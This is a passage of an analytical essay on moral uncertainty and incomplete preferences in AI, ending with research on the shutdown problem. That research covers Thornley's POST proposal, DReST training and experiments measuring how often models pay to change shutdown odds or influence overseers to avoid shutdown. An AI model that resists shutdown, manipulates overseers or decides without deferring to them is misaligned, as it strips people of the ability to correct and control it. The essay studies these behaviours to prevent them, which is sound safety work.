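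Gustafsson shows that the fault is general. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise its credence in one of them to 0.6, but not which one. After hearing the argument, it will choose between a risky option, which scores 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option, which scores 4 on both. Without a way to compare the theories, the agent can tell only that they disagree and that one is more probable, so it takes the risky option. My Favourite Theory, range normalisation and variance normalisation all lead to this choice. But whichever theory is true, the chance that the argument favours it is 0.6, so the policy of taking the risky option has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory, compared with 4 for the safe option.

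An arbitrary exchange rate would protect the agent from this loss, provided the rate never changes. Normalising once, over complete plans, would also work. In the two budget rounds, plans yield between 0 and 500 units on each view, so range normalisation sets the rate at one to one and leads to (400, 400). Gustafsson rejects this, as he rejects resolute choice, because it makes a present choice depend on options the agent can no longer reach. An AI willing to stick to plans can ignore that objection, but it could have avoided the loss without any exchange rate.

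### Domination by numbers

A fixed one-to-one rate doesn't vary with the menu, but it makes the AI's choices very sensitive to how many individuals are affected. Suppose one programme gives 1,000 people a benefit of one point each, and another gives a billion insects a thousandth of a point each. The first programme scores (1,000, 1,000), because the animal view counts people as well, and the second scores (0, 1,000,000). On the common scale, the AI should help the insects whenever its credence in the animal view is above 0.001. If the second programme reached ten billion insects, a credence above 0.0001 would be enough.

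Range normalisation and variance normalisation go to the other extreme. When these two programmes are the only options, both methods choose the one favoured by the view with more credence, so ten billion insects count for no more than a billion.

MacAskill and colleagues defend domination by numbers with an analogy. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have dominated any calculation of whether to go ahead, but nobody would have concluded that the end of the world must be less bad than it seems. Likewise, they argue, if a moral theory implies that more is at stake, the calculation should reflect that. They add that unease about tiny probabilities of enormous value is a problem for decision theory in general and arises with ordinary uncertainty too.

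The analogy holds where the theories share a unit. Losing the planet would have been equally bad whether or not Teller's hypothesis was true, and the AI's two views may likewise assign the same value to a person's welfare. But the result also depends on the estimate of a thousandth of a point per insect. If that estimate were a million times smaller, the billion insects would score 1 and the people would outweigh them at any credence. Adopting a one-to-one rate between the AI's views therefore settles much less than it may seem to, because the animal view contains its own exchange rate.

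### Bargaining and parliaments

Bargaining offers a way to choose without a common scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, model the views as negotiators and apply a version of John Nash's solution for bargaining between people. The disagreement point is what each negotiator would get if the talks failed. For every agreement, we work out each side's gain over that point and multiply the gains together, then pick the agreement with the largest product. If our credences in the views differ, we raise each gain to the power of the credence in that view before multiplying. Scoring the animal view in units a thousand times smaller would multiply every product by the same number and leave the winner unchanged.

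Suppose the AI's two negotiators can also agree to lotteries, which they value by expected score. Every efficient agreement is then X, Y or a lottery between them, because giving M or N any chance would leave both sides worse off than some lottery between X and Y. The disagreement point determines which of these agreements they reach.

| If the talks fail | Disagreement point | Chance of X in the bargain | Expected scores |
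|---|---|---|---|
| The AI runs N | (0, 900) | 0 | (1, 1000) |
| Each side gets its worst score | (0, 0) | 4/9 | (5, 556) |
| A coin toss decides who chooses | (5.5, 500) | 1/2 | (5.5, 500) |
| The AI runs M | (5, 50) | about 0.70 | (7.3, 303) |

With the same options, scores and credences, the chance of X ranges from 0 to 0.7 depending on what happens if bargaining breaks down. If the AI already runs N, the animal view's negotiator has little to lose from a breakdown and gets Y outright. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss using the coin toss as the breakdown outcome, or more generally a lottery in which each view's chance of dictating the choice equals its credence. This treats the views evenly and needs no comparison of stakes, but choosing it is a decision about fairness that the views themselves don't require. The bargain therefore depends on a judgement about what each view is entitled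 to, which partly substitutes for an exchange rate.

The outcome also depends on whether the negotiators settle the budget rounds separately or together. If they start from a coin-toss disagreement point and settle each round separately, they divide the money evenly both times and finish with (250, 250). If they settle both rounds at once, they agree on (400, 400). An AI that bargains afresh over each new problem also has no stable exchange rate, since it would split both the one-for-one round and the two-for-one round evenly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that their bargaining model behaves in many of the ways its supporters hoped, but so does maximising expected value with a suitable normalisation. They leave open which is better.

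In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores a version in which each view receives a share of the agent's resources proportional to the agent's credence in it. With equal credences, each of the AI's views would control $50 in each budget round. If they spent it separately, they would reach (250, 250). If the human view's representative lent its $50 in round 1 in return for the other side's $50 in round 2, they would reach (400, 400). Because the views trade in money, nobody has to compare human points with animal points. This version also limits domination by numbers, since adding insects increases what the animal view can achieve with its money but doesn't give it a larger share.

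Nick Bostrom proposed the moral parliament in 2009. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour proportional chances voting, under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This prevents a view with 51% of the delegates from deciding everything and gives the delegates a reason to compromise. In the four-programme example, each side can expect (5.5, 500) if both vote for their favourites. If there were a fifth programme that scored (7, 700), both would do better by agreeing on it. Both would reject M, which looks like the middle course, because it scores only (5, 50).

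*The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* also presents the other methods as parliaments with different rules, which helps show how much the outcome depends on the rules. Proportional chances voting serves the same role as the coin-toss disagreement point, and a majority rule would change what the delegates could demand. A parliament of this kind may leave the AI's gaps in place, since drawing lots between X and Y does not create a preference for either.

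### Believing a rate and acting on one

If the AI adopts a weight of 0.5 because a fixed weight prevents losses, it hasn't learned anything about how people and birds compare. A weight of 0.3 or 0.7 would have prevented the loss in the two budget rounds equally well, so preventing the loss is no evidence for any particular weight. Avoiding losses does give the AI a practical reason to act on some fixed weight, much as the danger of collisions gives drivers a reason to keep to one side of the road without making either side correct.

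Ross suggests that comparisons between moral theories hold because of facts about what an agent ought to do when it is unsure which theory is right. If so, and the AI ought to act on a weight of 0.5, then 0.5 is how the views compare, and the AI could believe the rate as well as act on it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the comparison explains what the agent ought to do, not the other way round. Someone with 20% credence in Peter Singer's view that we have strong duties to the distant poor should perhaps give money away, but only because so much is at stake if Singer is right. Even if Ross's account is correct, the need to avoid losses would not determine a rate. Riedener derives one from the agent's overall judgements about what to do, provided they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and never contradict a verdict on which all the theories agree. Gustafsson points out that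 many different sets of judgements meet these conditions, and each set yields its own rate.

Gustafsson still thinks that maximising expected value at an arbitrary rate may be the best approach to moral uncertainty, because it gives an agent's choices a consistent structure. The only alternative he leaves open is that rationality requires certainty about morality. That would remove the need for a rate but wouldn't help an agent that is uncertain.

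Whether the AI could later give up a rate it adopted for convenience depends on how it adopted the rate. If it kept its old preferences and followed the rate as a policy, it can stop whenever stopping wouldn't lead to a worse outcome by those preferences, even between the two budget rounds. For example, after spending the first $100 on animals, it can split the second $100 evenly and finish with (200, 450), which no other plan beats on both views.

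Replacing one rate with another is riskier. If the AI uses a weight of 0.9 in round 1 and 0.1 in round 2, it gives up a lot to help people, then gives up a lot to help animals, and finishes with (100, 100). Gustafsson's requirement that the rate stay constant therefore matters most during a sequence of connected choices. An AI can rarely be sure that its choices are unconnected, so it has an ongoing practical reason not to change its rate often.

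If the AI instead rewrites its preferences to include the exchange rate, goal preservation gives it a reason to keep the rate. Although it made the change for convenience in planning, it would keep the rate even if planning became so easy that it no longer needed one.

In ordinary choices, an observer could not distinguish the policy from the rewrite, and by Thornley's behavioural definition even the policy creates preferences while the AI follows it. An offer to change the rate would reveal the difference. Suppose a donor promises to add $1 to the third budget round, in which a dollar buys one unit of either kind, if the AI uses a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.3 in that round. The AI would finish with (400, 500) at 0.3, and with (501, 400) at 0.7 with the extra dollar. An AI that follows 0.3 only as a policy has no preference between these results and may accept. An AI with 0.3 written into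 its preferences values them at 470 and 430.3, so it must refuse.

The policy is better for an AI that may later find evidence about the correct rate, because it leaves the AI free to act on that evidence. But the AI must remember why it adopted the policy. If it came to treat a weight of 0.5 as a discovery, it would be more confident than its evidence justified and slower to change its mind.

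## Filling gaps by moral learning

An AI might try to find out what the exchange rate is instead of adopting one. Suppose two AIs start by allowing any weight from 0.1 to 0.9 on the human view, and both end with a weight of 0.6. One has read arguments about moral status that support 0.6, while the other has rewritten its preferences to 0.6 for convenience. They now make the same choices between programmes. But if somebody found a flaw in the arguments, only the first AI would have a reason to reconsider its weight, because the second never relied on them.

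The first AI has learned, because it always wanted to act on the correct rate and has changed only its opinion about that rate, while the second AI has changed what it wants.

Learning, unlike completion, can also remove preferences the AI already has. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the AI prefers a programme at (16, 0) to B = (0, 10), because even at a weight of 0.4 the programme scores 6.4 and B scores 6. If new evidence made a weight of 0.3 admissible, the programme would score 4.8 and B would score 7 at that weight, so the AI would lose the preference.

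### What evidence can settle

A = (10, 0) beats B when the weight on the human view is above 0.5 and loses when it is below. Evidence therefore settles the choice only if it puts the whole range of weights on one side of 0.5.

| Admissible weights | A against B | Human scores for A that would leave a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | Gap | 1.1 to 90 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Gap | 6.7 to 23.3 |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | Prefers A | 4.3 to 8.2 |

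Narrowing the range to between 0.3 and 0.6 leaves the gap between A and B open, although it settles many other choices. Narrowing it to between 0.55 and 0.7 makes the AI prefer A, but would leave a gap if A's human score were 6. To close every gap, the AI has to narrow the range to a single weight.

All this assumes that a correct rate exists. If there is no fact about how gains to people compare with gains to birds, nothing the AI observes can be evidence for one weight over another. The AI can still learn about the programmes' effects. Suppose it discovers that cheaper poultry helps households only half as much as it thought, so that A is (5, 0). With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, it then prefers B, but its range of weights has not changed, so it will have the same gap when it next compares a pair like the original A and B.

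If a long inquiry leaves the range at 0.3 to 0.6, the AI cannot tell from that result whether the question is hard or has no answer.

### What an answer would be worth

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, and raises it if the evidence might change what the agent does. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, set out the conditions for this result. The agent must maximise expected utility with a single probability function and update by conditionalisation, which means replacing each probability with the probability given the evidence. The evidence must also not change the value of the outcomes. Learning who the murderer is before reading a detective novel fails that last condition, because it spoils the book.

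Suppose the AI thinks the correct weight is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. If it must choose now, its expected score is 5 with either A or B. If it could first learn the correct weight, it would choose B at 0.3 and A at 0.7, and score 7 either way. Good's proof shows more generally that the best score for each possible weight, averaged across the weights, is never lower than the best average score an agent can get by choosing before it learns.

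If scores rise in proportion to the budget, the AI should be willing to spend up to two-sevenths of its budget, about 29%, on an inquiry certain to find the answer. If the inquiry points to the right weight only 60% of the time, the limit falls to about 7%, because the expected score after the inquiry is 5.4. If the two possible weights were 0.6 and 0.7, the answer would be worth nothing for this choice, since the AI would fund A in both cases. In general, according to the reference entry *Value of information*, the value of information depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be.

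These illustrative figures treat a point as worth the same whichever weight is correct, so they depend on the disputed claim that moral theories share a unit. To calculate them, the AI must also list in advance what an inquiry might find, which is harder for moral arguments that nobody has thought of yet than for a survey of poultry farms.

### Evidence that widens the range

Good's theorem does not extend to agents with sets of probability functions, such as an AI whose gap between A and B comes from ignorance. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld gave counterexamples in 2008.

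In Bradley and Steele's version, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The probability of black is exactly 0.5, because any shortage of black marbles in one urn is matched by a surplus in the other. But once the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 1. The expected value of a bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white was 1, and can now be anything from −1 to 3. This widening is called dilation. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that because of dilation an agent can be better off ignoring information, even if it is relevant.

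Moral evidence could have the same structure. Suppose exactly one of two arguments about moral status is sound, and each is equally likely to be. The correct weight is q if the first argument is sound and 1 − q if the second is. The AI knows only that q lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Its options are A+ = (11, 0), B = (0, 10) and a safe programme C = (3, 3).

| Option | Expected score before learning which argument is sound | Expected score afterwards |
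|---|---|---|
| A+ | 5.5 | 2.2 to 8.8 |
| B | 5 | 2 to 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

Before the AI learns which argument is sound, the unknown q cancels out and the AI prefers A+. Afterwards it cannot rank any of the three options. If it follows gamma-maximin, a cautious rule that picks the option with the highest minimum expected score, it will choose C. It can foresee this, so it would give up almost 2.5 points to avoid learning which argument is sound.

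The unanimity rule does better. Bradley and Steele prove that a rule of this kind sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it. For each probability function in the agent's set, the choices that maximize expected utility after the evidence comes in are among those the agent may make. By Good's theorem, learning and then making those choices has at least as much expected utility, under that function, as not learning. So not learning can never be certain to be better than learning. The proof assumes a precise utility function, though Bradley and Steele expect it to extend to sets of utilities without difficulty.

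They explain the difficulty by imagining the agent as a committee, an image that suits moral views well. Each member would welcome the evidence if they alone were to make the later choice, but none can count on that. An advocate of the human view might want a study of the poultry programme but fear that the AI will respond to the results by funding the programme.

In the example, an AI that can keep to a plan has no reason to give anything up to avoid learning which argument is sound. It can learn this, take A+ anyway, and still expect 5.5.

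Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives a different reason for refusing free evidence. If an agent is not certain that it will update by conditionalisation, rationality can require it to turn down free, relevant information. An AI could reasonably have this worry about moral arguments. A persuasive essay might move its weight from 0.5 to 0.8 without being good evidence for 0.8, and the AI might then be unable to tell that its preferences had changed for no good reason.

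### Keeping the question open

If evidence may arrive later, an AI does worse on average by permanently settling on a weight now. Take the AI that thinks the correct weight is 0.3 or 0.7. If it rewrites its preferences to use 0.3, it will choose B whatever evidence it later sees. B is worth 7 if 0.3 is correct and 3 if 0.7 is correct, for an average of 5. An AI that waits for the answer and acts on it gets 7 either way.

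The economist David Kreps studied this kind of flexibility in 1979. In his model, an agent first chooses a menu and later picks an option from it. If the agent never considers a larger menu worse, and its ranking of menus meets some further conditions, it behaves as if it were unsure of its future tastes and expected to pick its favorite option once it knew them. Here, a menu with only A or only B is worth 5, and a menu with both is worth 7.

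But Kreps assumes that the agent can rank any two menus, so an agent can value flexibility without having gaps. An AI that averages the two weights to 0.5 has complete preferences and can still change its mind when the evidence comes in. Option value therefore gives the AI a reason not to lock in a weight, but no reason to keep a gap if it could follow a provisional rate instead.

Kreps's result also applies whether tastes change through learning or for no reason, but the difference matters for an AI that expects to rewrite itself. If it expects to learn that the correct weight is 0.7, it has a reason to keep A available. It has no such reason if it expects only that a careless update will set its weight to 0.7, because by its present standards the new weight would be no better informed than the old one.

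Waiting can be worse than acting now. Suppose a year's delay reduces what the budget can achieve by 10%, and the AI has a 20% chance of learning the correct weight during that year. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × (0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 5) = 4.86, slightly less than the 5 it would get by acting now. With a 40% chance of an answer, waiting is worth 5.22. If there is no correct weight, waiting cannot help, because whichever programme the AI eventually chose, it could have had a larger version a year earlier. An AI that mistakes a gap with no answer for ignorance may therefore keep delaying and spending on research without getting any closer to a decision.

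### Settling a choice by commitment

Chang has proposed another way to choose between options when the reasons for each leave them on a par. A person can commit to one option and thereby create a new reason for choosing it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes such acts of will among the reasons on which people act, and gives the intention to pursue a specific career as an example.

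If the AI committed itself to the poultry programme in this way, it would not have learned that A was better. It could have committed to B instead without making a mistake, and no evidence could show that it had chosen wrongly. In this respect, commitment is closer to self-modification than to moral learning.

Committing to a programme differs from adopting a weight, though. An AI that changes its weight to 0.6 comes to rank A above B on moral grounds, and that ranking is false if the two programmes are on a par. If the AI instead commits to A, it can still judge that the programmes are on a par apart from its commitment. A commitment to one programme also need not determine how the AI compares people with birds in other choices, although a commitment to put people first in every choice would come close to adopting a rate.

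It is unclear whether an AI could commit itself in Chang's sense, which requires more than picking an option and sticking to it. Thornley's behavioural definition of preference cannot distinguish committing to A from merely picking it and sticking to it, since the AI reliably chooses A either way. The AI would also have to recognise that it faced a hard choice, and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that AI agents never identify cases of incommensurability.

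### Learning incomplete preferences from people

So far the AI has started with its own moral views. But designers often train AI systems on people's choices, and those people may have gaps in their own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a rich country without political freedom. That person may be unable to say that either is better. Experiments also find incomplete preferences. Yet the usual methods of learning from human feedback assume that a single number for each outcome can explain what people choose.

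They suggest giving each outcome several scores or a range of scores, so that a system can represent the gap. They also propose modelling human decisions in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, compares those evaluations as far as possible, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked. This proposal for modelling people is part of a broad critical review, and it does not establish that a system trained this way would learn the right gaps.

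*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) develops an assistance game, a mathematical model in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but must learn them from the human's choices. The robot can carry out a new proposal, keep the status quo, or defer to the human, who then chooses between the two.

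A robot can learn two utility functions at once if the human is allowed to answer "both". In one example, the first option scores (9.47, 3.05) on the human's two hidden functions and the second scores (7.25, 1.79), so the human chooses the first. A third option scores (9.1, 8.88), which is worse than the first option on one function and better on the other, so the human selects both. From 100 such choices, the robot recovers the shape of each function but not its units, because stretching either function would leave the choices unchanged. It therefore learns what each function favours, but not how much of one is worth a given amount of the other.

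In the model, the human already has settled utility functions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) similarly assumes a single objective that the human knows and the robot does not. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models people who are still learning their own preferences, and lets the robot influence how they learn. This better describes someone trying to work out a correct exchange rate. But if there is no correct rate, a robot that steers the person towards a particular rate is helping to create a preference.

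### Mistaking a gap for missing data

Most preference data do not allow the answer "both". Benavoli and colleagues point out that the people who compare answers from language models usually have to pick one, even if they find the answers incomparable. They model a rational human who deals with this by drawing a fresh weight for each forced choice, from a distribution with average t and strength s (a higher s means less variation). The probability that the human picks x over y is then approximately:

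Φ( difference in overall score at weight t / (τ × |difference on the first function − difference on the second|) ), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A robot that assumes a single utility function will mistake the variation for error.

Suppose the AI learns from one of the foundation's trustees, who holds both moral views and draws weights with t = 0.55 and s = 100. The next table uses illustrative numbers to compare the trustee with someone who always uses a weight of 0.55 but makes random errors of a constant size. The error size is set so that both people choose A over B equally often.

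| Choice | Trustee with a gap | Fixed weight with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 84% | 84% |
| A+ over B | 93% | 94% |
| A+ over A | 100% | 71% |

An AI that saw only choices between people and birds could hardly tell these two apart. It would conclude that the trustee thinks the correct weight is 0.55 and sometimes makes mistakes, and more data of the same kind would make it more confident. Choices between A+ and A reveal the difference, because both views agree on them and the trustee never gets them wrong.

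The mistake also affects whether the AI asks for permission. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is never the best choice for a robot that is certain of the human's utility function and thinks the human makes errors. At a weight of 0.55, A is worth 5.5 and B is worth 4.5. If the AI defers, it expects the trustee to choose A 84% of the time, for an average of 5.34. This is less than 5.5, so the AI funds A without asking. After filling a gap in the trustee's preferences, it has treated the trustee's hesitation as a reason to decide without the trustee.

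Allowing people to express gaps removes this result for rational humans. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no alternative is then better on every function than deferring to such a human, even if the robot is certain. But this permits the robot to defer without requiring it to. Suppose the foundation is running A and the AI proposes B. In the model, the human keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better, so deferring leads to (10, 0) and imposing B leads to (0, 10). Neither outcome is better on both views. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot takes no action in such cases, but a designer would have to add that rule, because it does not follow from the preferences the robot has learned.

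Even the answer "both" can be ambiguous. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish true incomparability from a limited ability to notice small differences. Someone with a fixed weight of 0.5 who cannot detect differences of less than 1 point would answer "both" for A and B, which each score 5. They would also answer "both" for A+ and A, which score 5.5 and 5, whereas the trustee would choose A+.

Comparisons of this sort cannot show whether the trustee's gap exists because the trustee doesn't know the correct exchange rate or because there isn't one, since the trustee would make the same choices in both cases. An AI that assumes the trustee doesn't know the rate will keep asking for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that people often construct their preferences from their values when they face a decision. If the AI asks often enough, the trustee may therefore make up a rate, and the AI would record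 it as something the trustee had believed all along.

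## Whether designers can make gaps last

A designer may want an AI's gaps to last. With moral views, the reason might be that nobody has authorised the AI to decide how people compare with birds. The most developed method for deliberately giving an AI gaps comes from research on shutdown, where Thornley wants them for a different reason.

### Why shutdown calls for a gap

An agent that expects to achieve more by running longer has a reason to stop people from turning it off. *The Shutdown Problem* contains a theorem about an agent that can keep a shutdown button from being pressed, press it or leave it alone. Thorstad (2026) restates the result in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*: an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably keep it from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press it. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026)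 point out in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that this theorem and several like it assume complete preferences.

Indifference would be too fragile for this purpose. An agent indifferent between shutdown today and shutdown tomorrow would prefer tomorrow if it could make one more paperclip then. An agent with a gap between the two options can still lack a preference when the extra paperclip is added.

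This is why POST has two parts. The agent has gaps between trajectories (courses of action) of different lengths, and preferences between many trajectories of the same length. For example, a paperclip-maker of this kind prefers five paperclips to four if shutdown comes at the same time either way, but has no preference between four paperclips with shutdown today and five with shutdown tomorrow.

Thornley intends POST as a safeguard, so that if training gives an agent the wrong goals, people could still turn it off and retrain it as often as necessary. He expects POST to be easier to instil than good values, because it is a simple condition and a trainer can always see how long an agent ran. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether it is easier.

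### Rewarding an agent for varying its running time

The training method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent attempts the same task many times, and the reward for each attempt is:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the attempt number, a is the number of earlier attempts with the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. c is the value of the coins the agent collected, and m is the highest value it could have collected at the length it chose. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

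In one of the small grid-shaped mazes that Cullen and colleagues use, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the default shutdown time, but it can reach a coin worth 4 only if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary reward would teach it to always press the button. Under DReST, c/m is 1 for either coin, so the agent gains nothing from the longer run itself, though it still gains from collecting the best coin available at each length.

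The other factor makes repetition costly. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the second attempt pays 0.949 if the agent repeats its first length and 1.054 if it changes. If it always collects the best coin available, its expected total over two attempts is:

| How the agent chooses a length | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| The same length both times | 1.949 |
| A fair coin toss each time | 2.001 |
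| One length, then the other | 2.054 |

Deliberately alternating between lengths earns the most reward, so the trainer prevents the agent from observing or remembering the lengths of its earlier attempts. Every attempt then looks the same to the agent, and it can do no better than choose a length by tossing a fair coin. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) proved more generally in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that, over any series of more than one attempt, a policy that maximises the reward chooses among the available lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each length.

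They also introduced two measures. Usefulness is the expected share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. Their agents learned to be useful and neutral, but these agents used a basic learning algorithm, tabular REINFORCE, and navigated a single maze.

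### Does the pattern carry over to new tasks?

Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 mazes built from new designs. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of such choices and tested it on 1,000 more.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
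|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |

The gain in usefulness surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents did better than the DReST agents on the training mazes but worse on new ones, so random choice may have kept the DReST agents from memorising the training set.

In the language model's test, the longer run always offered a coin worth 1 to 25 points more. The model still took the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times, and never took an inferior option of either length. An indifferent model would have chosen the longer run for the extra points, so this looks like a gap by the behavioural definition of preference.

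A further test measured how often models would influence a human overseer to avoid shutdown. Models trained with the ordinary reward did so on 91% of 100 prompts, and DReST models on 47%. The drop is large, but 47% is roughly what a model would score by choosing between two options at random.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* addresses this problem. It covers two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and office tasks such as writing a policy memo. On kinds of tasks that were not in the training set, DReST training lowered the probability of choosing the longer run from 0.995 to 0.487 for Qwen and from 0.789 to 0.502 for Llama.

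The models then faced 500 prompts in which they could pay to change the odds of shutdown. In one of them, the model is drafting a mayor's speech:

| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend time changing the odds | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximised its expected score would change the odds, but one that ignored the odds would leave them alone, because it would lose a point by interfering no matter when shutdown came.

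| Model | Average probability of interfering, before and after DReST | Prompts where interfering was the likelier choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.620, 0.297 | 59.4%, 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.418, 0.227 | 53.0%, 0.0% |

Both models ended with a probability of interfering well below one half, so general randomness cannot explain the result. Both still fall short of the theory, under which the agent never gives anything up to interfere. If Qwen picked its answers according to these probabilities, it would interfere about three times in ten.

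On control prompts, Qwen favoured interfering with shutdown when that raised the score at every shutdown time, and chose roughly evenly when interfering carried no penalty. Llama became reluctant to interfere even in the first case, so it may have learned to avoid interfering rather than to ignore the odds of shutdown.

### From gaps in training to a full ranking in use

POST is about trajectories, but an agent in the world chooses between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley argues that a competent agent never gives any running time a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could raise it. Resisting shutdown might cut the chance of an early shutdown from 0.99 to 0.01, but early and late shutdown both remain possible either way. He calls options that leave the same running times possible same-length lotteries.

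His argument then runs in three steps:

1. Given POST and three conditions that he expects competent agents to meet, the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. One of the three conditions is Negative Dominance, the principle behind Lederman's puzzle about marbles and matchsticks.
2. The agent also satisfies a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). Suppose it lacks a preference between any two of a lottery's possible results. It then prefers this lottery to one that makes some of the results worse and none better, even if the worsened lottery also changes how likely each result is.
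3. It follows that the agent is neutral, meaning that it never pays to shift probability between running times. Resisting shutdown almost always uses up resources that could have served the agent's goals, so a neutral agent almost never resists.

The case for ILPACS rests partly on consistency. Suppose customers at the ice-cream shop with the wheel can choose a flavour or spin on Mondays, but on Tuesdays they must spin and can bribe the server. It would be strange to spin willingly on Monday and pay the bribe on Tuesday. Thornley also expects training to encourage ILPACS. A coffee-fetching robot that bribed the barista to hand it the left of two identical cups would waste its user's money, so the trainer would correct it.

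Neutrality leaves some choices open, so Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Under this condition, the agent adds up its expected utility at each possible running time and ignores how likely each time is. Suppose it can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is worth $1 at the short running time and $1 at the long one, for a sum of $2. The second is worth $0 and $3, for a sum of $3, so the agent chooses the second.

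The sum makes sense only if there is a rate for comparing a dollar earned in a short run with a dollar earned in a long one. The designer sets this rate by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable pairs of lotteries. With the rate fixed, a Neutrality+ agent can rank any two same-length lotteries. Thornley thinks the agent will face only choices of this kind in use, so he remarks that its preferences will be complete over all the options it actually has. The gaps matter in training because they make the agent ignore the odds of shutdown later on.

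The argument has exceptions. An agent might think that still running after it resisted would be evidence of its own power, and so of large gains to come. In Thornley's example, allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip after a short run and 3 after a long one, while resisting yields 0 and 10. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, but adding the figures favours resisting, by 10 to 4. He expects little harm from this, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power. The agent would put very little effort into resisting, which in his example improves its chance of survival by only 0.0001.

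### Would such an agent complete itself?

Wentworth and Lorell expect proposals like Thornley's to fail because of their randomised contract, which would work here on three trajectories: a short run with one paperclip, a short run with two, and a long run with five. A POST agent prefers the second to the first and has a gap between the long run and each of the short ones. The contract might make it prefer the long run to the short run with one paperclip. The agent would then have a preference about when to be shut down and a reason to act on it. A completion that gave two moral views equal weight could preserve both without disaster, but any completion that creates a preference about when to be shut down is a failure.

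Thornley holds that POST can be maintained because resolute choice already avoids the losses. His point about deployment adds a second defence, although applying it to Wentworth is an inference. The contract requires three options with gaps among them, so an agent that can rank every pair of options it will ever meet gains nothing from the contract.

The pressure to change may then come from somewhere else. Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents violate Independence, the axiom about mixing gambles. In his example, a coin toss decides whether the agent receives a fixed result or must choose between X and Y. X makes an early shutdown likely, and Y makes it unlikely at the cost of one unit in a long run. The fixed result is a long run worth 1. Adding expected utilities gives:

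| When the agent evaluates | X, short run + long run | Y, short run + long run | It prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1 + 1.83 = 2.83 | 1 + 2.78 = 3.78 | Y |
| After the toss, with the choice before it | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 5 = 6 | X |

Before the toss, the agent would like to bind itself to choose Y, which amounts to resisting shutdown. It could bind itself by rewriting its preferences. Thornley grants this concern but answers that binding oneself is likely to be difficult and use up resources.

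The answer is in tension with his other defence. A fully resolute agent doesn't need to rewrite anything, because it can plan to choose Y and carry out the plan after the toss, against its preference at that point. So the habit of keeping plans, which protects the gaps, could undo the neutrality they were meant to produce. But a weaker habit is enough to protect the gaps. The agent consults its earlier plan when it has no preference between its present options, and otherwise follows its preference. An agent with this habit avoids the souring loss and still chooses X, so designers who train plan-keeping would have to train this version.

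### Thorstad's doubts about the bargain

Thorstad questions whether the shutdown problem is serious enough to justify such measures. The theorem concerns what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. A dog may prefer eating something foul to not eating it, yet drop it on command. A request to shut down can also be evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. Anyone arguing that agents would resist shutdown even when catastrophe threatened would have to show that those agents cared very little about human wishes.

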